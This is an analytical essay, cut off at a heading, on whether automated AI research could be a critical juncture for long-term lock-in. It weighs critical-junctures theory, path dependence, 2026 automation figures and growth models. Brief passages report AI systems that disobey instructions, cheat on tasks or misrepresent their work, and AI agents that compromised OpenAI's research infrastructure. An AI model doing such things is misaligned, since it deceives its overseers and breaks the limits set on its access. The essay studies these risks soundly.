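# Automation of AI research as a critical juncture for lock-in

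## The question and the terms it needs

AI research automation means using AI systems to design, code, test and train new AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do most of this work within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite figures from the developer Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They are concerned about both the speed of AI progress and its effect on power, because a burst of progress could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

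Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another on the day AI takes over their research. Those three months are the leader's time lead, the time the follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. Each developer has written a model specification, a document that sets out the values and behaviour it trains its models towards. The two specifications differ on something important, such as whom a model should obey when its developer and its government give opposite orders. In most industries, a three-month gap would no longer matter ten years later. Would this one still shape the world in a hundred years, or a million? And would the leader's answer about obedience last as long?

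### Critical junctures

Political scientists call short periods with long consequences critical junctures. The idea belongs to historical institutionalism, which sees institutions as stable for long stretches, with brief phases between them when much more is possible. Scholars often used the term loosely. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen proposed defining it more strictly as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

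A period must pass four tests to count as a critical juncture. It must be short compared with its effects. More than one outcome must be possible while it lasts. People's choices during the period must determine which of those outcomes occurs. That outcome must then be hard to reverse.

A critical juncture must be short relative to how long its effects last. Capoccia and Kelemen would accept a decade as a critical juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but not for one observed the following year. Even a ten-year transition to automated research would therefore easily be short enough, if its results lasted as long as the strongest claims about AI imply.

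Openness is harder to establish, because it concerns things that did not happen. In a later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia asks the analyst to show which options decision-makers really had, not just which ones can be imagined, and how close they came to taking them. The outcome can be open even if the institution ends up unchanged, a case that Capoccia and Kelemen call a near miss. So if today's leading developers still lead after AI has taken over research, that alone would not show that no other outcome had been possible.

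The requirement that choices decide the outcome is the hardest for the AI case to meet. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a juncture from a tipping point, where a cause that has built up for years crosses a threshold and the outcome changes fast. The two can look the same from outside, but at a tipping point the outcome had been growing more likely all along, and there was no short window in which decisions mattered unusually much. If the leader wins because it spent five years buying more chips than anyone else, its advantage only becomes visible when AI research is automated, and anyone who wanted a different result would have had to act earlier.

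Some scholars would still call that a juncture. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose view Capoccia summarises, have in mind a large disruption that magnifies small existing differences between countries, which then diverge. This nearly describes the three-month gap. But on this view the outcome depends mostly on the gap and rather little on the decisions, so it would support the claim that whoever leads on the day will win much more than the claim that what people choose in the following months matters.

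Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that this dispute tends to conflate. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what can happen, and productive conditions make cases diverge while those constraints are loose. Something must then reinforce the divergence after the juncture closes. Automated research looks like a permissive condition because it removes a limit that has held so far, the supply of skilled human researchers. It does not by itself determine who wins or which values prevail. Productive conditions would include how fast the leader chooses to go, what it writes in its specification, whom it lets use its best models, and when a government steps in.

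### Path dependence

Economists have described a mechanism that can make outcomes hard to reverse, called path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines a process as path dependent when its outcomes depend on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions. Railway gauge is an example. The British engineer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but a new line gains by matching its neighbours, so each adoption of Stephenson's gauge made the next more likely. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it.

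The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the basic version, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

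Puffert gives numbers for this. With no adopters on either side, a user who prefers B gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A. Every ten adopters add 1 to a technology's payoff. That user will therefore switch to A once

8 + (adopters of A ÷ 10) > 10 + (adopters of B ÷ 10),

which happens when A is more than 20 adopters ahead.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Payoff from A, for a user who prefers B | Payoff from B, for the same user | Choice |
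|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 11 | 13 | B |
| 50 | 40 | 13 | 14 | B |
| 90 | 60 | 17 | 16 | A |

Past that threshold everyone picks A, including people who would have preferred B, and the lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets more than 20 ahead. Below the threshold, the lead rises and falls at random, like a running count of coin tosses. A technology that is ten adopters ahead has about a three in four chance of winning, according to the standard formula for such a random walk.

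The threshold also depends on how strong the feedback is. If every ten adopters added 2 instead of 1, a lead of just over 10 would be enough. So whether a three-month lead is big or small depends on how strongly being ahead helps a developer get further ahead.

Arthur had set out the model six years earlier in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and two of its results bear on AI. He found that after lock-in, a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, because the gap keeps widening, but a large enough subsidy can swing the whole market to that technology. He also found that if the increasing returns run out and each technology's payoff levels off, the two can go on sharing the market. A leading AI developer could likewise go on sharing the market with rivals if its gains from being ahead stopped after a year or two.

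The model fits AI developers imperfectly because nobody in it owns technology A or B, so nobody promotes either one. Puffert recounts an objection that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis based on this. They argue that people who can see a worse technology is about to win have reason to prevent it, and that the owner of the better one can sell below cost to attract early users. Puffert replies that foresight about new technologies is usually poor, and that path dependence can also settle who wins and who loses, even where the efficiency of the outcome is not in dispute. The second reply is the one that matters for AI, because two developers can both see the race coming and spend heavily to win it, and the result can still depend just as much on who was ahead at the start.

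Capoccia and Kelemen object instead that models of this kind leave out power. In one of Arthur's examples, cars have just arrived on an island and drivers drift by chance towards one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in France, an official rule to keep right was introduced in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it across much of Europe. AI looks more like the French case, because a handful of companies and governments make the important decisions, and one of them could in principle overturn what the market had settled.

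### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in in the economists' sense can end when someone powerful or rich enough wants it to. Writers on AI and the long-term future use the term in a much stronger sense, for a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or which values they rule by, will very probably persist for a very long time.

The most careful definition comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still possible. To make these probabilities more than personal guesses, they imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which every powerful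 actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely ever to adopt others. They reserve the term for cases lasting at least millions of years.

They mainly argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that keep to chosen values over such spans, in part because software can be copied exactly and does not age. They define AGI as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

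Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also explain why they did not use an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, who described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. That definition leaves unclear who must find change impossible. An AI system that strongly prefers the present order might be able to change it but never do so. Their definition instead depends on how probable a change is, regardless of who is able to make it.

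William MacAskill, also a philosopher, calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers a broader idea. The effect must be one that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. Either country's system of government might change so much over the following centuries that no particular feature lasts, but which country became dominant could still matter enormously.

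The two ideas are close. MacAskill says that lock-in, on the 2023 definition, is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. But in practice one can occur without the other. If the leading developer's successors rewrote its model specification every few years for a century, until nothing of the original text was left, someone looking for a surviving rule would find none. MacAskill could answer that the follower's successors would have rewritten theirs into something else, and that the world is still living with the difference. His version covers more of what people care about, but evidence for it can fall well short of showing that any given value or company will last.

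Both ideas require an outcome to last far longer than the political scientists do. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier 1991) describes transitions that may shape politics "for years to come". If a developer pulled ahead in 2028 because of choices it made that year, and stayed ahead until 2070, the episode would pass all four tests for a critical juncture but fall far short of lock-in.

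### Lead, dominance and lasting control

Much loose talk about an AI race runs together being ahead, being able to dominate, and staying dominant. A firm can lead without dominating anyone, as the leader of most industries does. For dominance in the full sense the usual term is decisive strategic advantage, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and notes that it depends on the situation: a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. For the same reason, a system that would be decisive against rivals who stood still might not be decisive against rivals three months behind. (The research organisation RAND uses a related term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback widens until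 a follower can no longer restore the balance.)

It is hard to say who has ever held such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), readers argued about the first year of the American nuclear monopoly. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities, and chose not to. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace found the first view plausible but added that a small group inside the United States would have struggled to dominate the world that way. The same caveat applies to AI companies, which operate inside states that have armies and courts.

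Dominance may also be temporary. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies overthrew it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give both examples, but argue that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI, where invasion, rebellion and the deaths of rulers might matter less. Even so, lasting control would be unprecedented.

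### The argument in five premises

The case for lock-in through automated research can now be set out as a chain.

1. **AI comes to do most AI research.** In the limit this is full automation, where no step needs a human.
2. **Progress then accelerates.** Better AI makes a better research workforce, which makes better AI. Chan and colleagues list four things that push the other way: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps such as long training runs that simply take time.
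3. **Acceleration enlarges the leader's advantage.** This does not follow from acceleration alone, since followers may speed up too. But if both developers come to move ten times as fast and stay three months apart, those three months hold two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The time lead is unchanged, while the capability gap, the difference between their systems on the same date, has grown a great deal.
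4. **Followers do not catch up in time.** Knowledge, models and technology spread from leaders to others, a process called diffusion, which Chan and colleagues think could help to preserve checks on power. "In time" means before the leader has used its advantage.
5. **The leader turns its advantage into lasting control.** A state might, for example, convert a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. It would then have to keep what it had won.

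The whole argument is less likely to be true than any one of its premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about one chance in three. This estimate covers only one route to lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe another, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution together. That route would need neither a sudden acceleration nor a runaway leader, so lock-in could still happen if the second or third premise were false.

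The chain also does not bear equally on everything that might be locked in. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a period is critical only with respect to a particular thing. A crisis can transform a country's party system, for example, without changing its type of regime. For AI, at least three things need separate assessments: the actor that leads, the values AI systems carry, and the institutions that govern AI.

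The leading actor's position depends on all five premises, but the persistence of its values might not. If followers catch up by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of the leader's, they could adopt some of the leader's values while ending its lead. A company could also stay in front for decades while its specification changes beyond recognition. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. Institutions can also change independently of both the lead and the values. For example, a government could take control of the leading developer the week after its research became fully automated. The same models, trained on the same specification, would still be ahead of everyone else's, but different people would control them.

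## What it means for AI to do most AI research

The first premise of the argument for lock-in, that AI comes to do most AI research, can mean at least four things. AI could write most of a developer's code, finish most research tasks while people supervise only at a high level, make the whole research process run several times as fast, or do all of the research (full automation). By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and no developer had fully automated its research. How far developers had got between those two points depends on what one measures.

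*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Coding belongs mostly to the design stage. The paper counts any use of AI in these stages as automation, from suggesting a hypothesis to replacing the whole team. By that definition, automation began years ago, and the useful question is how far it has gone.

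### Code, tasks and time

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to calculate, but it shows little about how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. So even if AI wrote all the code, people might still do all of the research and much of the engineering.

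More code does not always mean more progress, either. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. For example, a researcher who used to write 100 lines for an experiment might still write them, while an AI adds 900 lines of extra tests and charts that she would never have bothered with. AI would then write 90% of her code without saving her any time.

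The share of research tasks that AI finishes under light supervision is a closer measure of how much AI research AI does. Anthropic's figure for this share, which Chan and colleagues cite, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, where "leads" is Anthropic's own word for its model Claude finishing a task under light supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

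A simple formula shows how much faster research could run as a result. Suppose AI removes some share of the time that research used to take and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time removed).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 26% of the work took no time, research that now takes a 40-hour week would take 29.6 hours, so research would run 1.35 times as fast.

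| Share of research time that AI removes | Hours left from a 40-hour week | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| 51% | 19.6 | 2.04 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100 |

Anthropic's 80% figure is a share of code. If it were a share of research time, Anthropic's research would already run five times as fast. The table also shows that "most" is a weak word here, because AI that removes 51% of the work does most of it but only doubles the pace.

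The formula holds only if the shares measure time. If AI took over a quarter of all tasks but those tasks had taken only a tenth of the hours, the speed would rise by only 11%. The formula also assumes that AI does its part of the work instantly. If AI did its 26% three times as fast as people did, the speed-up would be 1.21 instead of 1.35, and the time people spend checking the results would reduce it further.

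Another assumption, that the mix of tasks stays fixed, is probably wrong. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. When analysis becomes easier, people request more of it, so AI's share of the work rises even if the human part takes as long as before.

By contrast, assuming that the rest of the work is unchanged underestimates the speedup, because people also use AI on the tasks they still do themselves. If AI removed 26% of the work and helped people do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast, research would run twice as fast overall. Removing the 26% can therefore speed up research by a factor of at most 1.35 by itself, but the whole process could be moving faster than that.

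### Inside OpenAI, and where AI still fails

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

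Measured in hours, agents now do about three quarters of the work at OpenAI (3.1 of every 4.1 hours). But an hour of an agent's time may contribute far less than an hour of a researcher's, since researchers can run four agents at once and throw away what three of them produce. Occasionally, it may contribute far more.

OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, very little of it was high-level planning. This is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because an agent could choose a direction in one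 sentence and then write thousands of lines to carry it out.

These agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did. OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some of the company's own research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

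AI systems have also had real successes in research. Chan and colleagues point to systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and to others that sometimes predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshop standards can be somewhat lower than those of the main programme. Overall, the record suggests that AI systems are very good at some stages of research, unreliable at others and hard to leave unsupervised for long.

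### How much faster research has become

The speed of the whole process matters most for the rest of the argument, and it is the hardest of these things to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, surveyed users of AI tools in the spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR thinks even these value estimates may be too high. In a separate review that May, METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence either way, because it had a small sample and coarse answer options, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

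Researchers would normally settle such a question with a controlled trial, in which they let developers use AI on a random selection of tasks, forbid it on the others, and compare the times. But in METR's trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so its result is probably a lower bound on the speedup from AI.

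The best outside evidence on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying surveys and internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

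The doubling is quite uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier research may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can check the weaker evidence but have to trust METR's assessment of what was redacted.

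If progress really has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra treats AI progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers' labour is only one input to better methods, because ideas need testing and tests need computing power. If the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experiment compute, tripling that pace through labour alone requires nine times the labour.

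Cotra's range for the speed-up at this stage is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. She means that researchers get through ten days' work in one, not that there are ten times as many of them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower requirement, with a guess that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had argued that a doubling would take roughly ten times the boost it was observing at the time. A reported fourfold boost could therefore mean that progress had nearly doubled or barely changed.

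Cotra's tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 26%. On the simple formula, researchers become ten times as fast only when AI removes 90% of their work. If AI removed just 26%, they would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to reach the same speed-up. The share may have risen since August, and AI may have changed the mix of tasks so much that the formula no longer applies. But the tenfold figure also depends on a chain of assumptions that starts from a disputed doubling. The same steps applied to 1.4, the estimate that includes other companies' models, give a labour speed-up of about three. That seems easier to reconcile with the 26%, though neither number is well established.

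### Forecasts

Forecasts usually rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Chan and colleagues noted in September 2026 that the time horizon first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, they expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

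Their date allows for the trend to slow. Anthropic reports that, in METR's tests, its Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. At the recent pace, five more doublings would take only fifteen months and bring that to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. But a model that succeeds half of the time at three-month projects with clear answers would still be far from able to replace the person who chooses the projects.

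OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that works under human supervision, so even complete success would fall short of full automation. The earliest projected date comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for AI-led work and projected that Claude would lead research inside the company by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection uses less than a year of data and assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones.

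Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of progress, though. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that many people thought extreme.

### Why researchers disagree

Some of the disagreement predates these figures. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

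Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets good at coding and then moves into research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but researchers raised doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews, usually because of technical limits. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while the academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles.

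These counts describe only the people who agreed to be interviewed. Many of them had published on the subject, attended workshops about it or been personally recommended, so they had probably thought about it more than most researchers. One author did the main coding of the transcripts alone, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories for some of the results. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the counts.

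Participants disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to automate coming up with ideas. Fifteen distinguished thinking up research from carrying it out, and they often expected the thinking to be harder to automate. One professor saw no such barrier, because he thought much of what researchers do is search through a huge number of possible settings and designs, which AI can keep doing as long as it can measure the results. But a PhD student thought nobody can evaluate the most important ideas in advance. Two others said that AI can already produce ideas in bulk, and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad ones.

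This explains how two experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The professor sees a jump from 1% to 26% in five months as a search process getting better and expects it to continue, while the student sees AI taking over the parts of research that were always going to be automated first. Evidence that AI can sometimes pick winning ideas better than experts counts against the student's view, but the test involved choosing between two ready-made ideas, which is much easier than coming up with one that changes the field.

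The company researchers and the academics also explained each other's views by pointing to their circumstances. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture where people are rewarded for criticism and remember decades of broken promises, and some sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors. All the participants spoke before the sharp rise that Anthropic reported in 2026, so some of the doubters may well have changed their minds since.

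Definitions of automated AI research also vary, so two people can disagree about whether it has happened and both be right. Field and colleagues defined automated research systems for participants as those "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They had deliberately widened an earlier definition, which required a system that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. Systems in use in 2026 easily meet the wider definition but plainly fail the narrower one.

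### Whether a gradual rise contains a juncture

One company researcher in the study objected to the idea that someone would one day try automated research and suddenly get it working. "To me, it seems much more gradual," the researcher said. If that is correct, there might seem to be no critical juncture to look for.

But a gradual rise in AI's share of the work can produce an abrupt rise in speed. Between March and August 2026, Anthropic's figure grew by about five percentage points a month. As an illustration, if it continued at that rate and the simple formula held, AI would do 51% of the work in January 2027, 90% in September and 99% in November. The maximum speed-up would take five months to go from 1.35 to 2, eight more to reach 10, and less than two more to reach 100. Real research would never follow that curve to the end, because experiments and training runs take time however good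 the researchers are. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. Even so, much of the possible speed-up would come from automating the last few tasks that people still do.

An abrupt change in speed could be a tipping point without being a critical juncture, if nobody's choices at the time affect the result. So a measure of speed could show when a lead might start to widen, but not whether anyone's choices could still affect the result.

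Full automation would be a poor marker of the juncture, because people who waited for it might notice the juncture only after it had passed. A developer whose AI did everything except sign the approval for each large training run would not have fully automated its research, but it would work almost as fast as if it had. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

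Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold that the company reaches when progress runs twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automated research plausibly explains the difference. It has been hard to tell whether and when Anthropic reached this threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic publicly put the effect of AI in August at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its review of the August report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. By November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it had already done so.

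A decision is easier to date than a change in the percentage of research that AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, including a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval and a survey of how developers use AI in high-stakes choices such as setting research priorities, starting training runs and releasing models. If a developer lets its AI choose the next big training run, identifiable people decided to allow this on a particular date, and they could have refused. Such a decision fits the political scientists' idea of a juncture far better than a percentage does.

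Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest that a company can still choose to slow its AI research, but that one such choice may achieve little. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on one class of model, called Astra. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. But researchers shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's total effort barely changed.

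Outsiders may not see such decisions. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their research-capable models to themselves. Even a published list of permissions could mislead, because it might show that a person approves every large training run when that person has not turned one down for months. How often people overrule the AI, and what happens when they do, would be a better test of whether they still make the decisions.

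## Whether automated research speeds itself up

If AI does most of a developer's research, that research will probably go faster. The second premise in the argument for lock-in is the stronger claim that progress would keep accelerating, even if the developer never bought another chip. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) counts nearly everything except hardware as software: a model's design, its training methods, its data and the tools built around it.

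### The feedback loop

The process would start with a jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million working days of research every day. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the words and fragments of words that models read and write), and in one set of research tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would put all of this capacity into research.

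These researchers would then look for better software. Some discoveries would reduce the computing power each AI needs, so the same chips could run more researchers. Others would make the next model more capable, so each researcher would get more done. The developer could use the improved AI almost immediately, whereas making better chips requires factories that take years to build. The larger or more capable workforce would then look for further improvements.

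The jump happens only once, so any continuing acceleration has to come from the loop. The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady.

### The growth model

Most analyses use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies. Let A stand for the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third as much computing power as last year's to train an equally good model, A has tripled. Let L stand for research labour. Then

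growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Under full automation, L rises along with A, because better software means more or better researchers. If L is proportional to A, the equation becomes

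growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

with a different constant. Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. At exactly 1, software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. Below 1, progress fades.

Here is one example of each, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling of software quality that takes six months:

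| r | β | Months for each of the first five doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | Accelerates |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Stays steady |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | Fades |

Taken literally, the first row implies that software quality reaches infinity in less than 21 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

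An r below 1 does not rule out a large burst of progress, because the initial jump in labour matters too. Suppose software doubles every six months before automation, r is 0.5 (with λ at 0.5 and β at 1), and automation multiplies research labour by 100 overnight. If nothing else holds research back, progress at first runs ten times as fast, then slows. It returns to its old pace after about 16 months, by which time software is 100 times better. The same improvement would have taken 40 months at the old pace.

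### What the data say about r

The most widely used estimates of r come from Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field, and input by counting the papers published in it. They then used Bayesian inference, a statistical method, to estimate a range of plausible values for r in each field.

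The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with very wide 90% ranges. The range for language models, which had the highest estimate, is 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in both.

Papers are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power 3.7-fold, while software in the field became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, and found an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

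Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of software progress, in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. With that rate and the same inputs, r would be about 1.6, back above 1. The comparison is rough, because inputs may also have grown faster in the later period, but it shows how much r depends on a growth rate that nobody knows precisely. All these estimates also leave out experiment compute. If that stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill's correction would cut every estimate by about two thirds, to below 1.

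Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

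This result depends on the difference between λ and β, while r depends only on their ratio. The table below keeps r at 1.39, the value that Chan and colleagues' averages imply, and changes only λ and β.

| λ | β | Months until the pace is tenfold | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 | about 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 | about 4,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 44 | about 15-million-fold |

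The λ of 1.40 in the first row is a problem because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates with this feature unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate the two exponents separately, but hope that the ratio is more reliable. If so, the evidence that progress would accelerate is stronger than the evidence that it would take a year and a half to reach ten times the pace. However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out the initial jump in labour, so the early months could be much faster than they estimate.

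### Would the old pattern hold?

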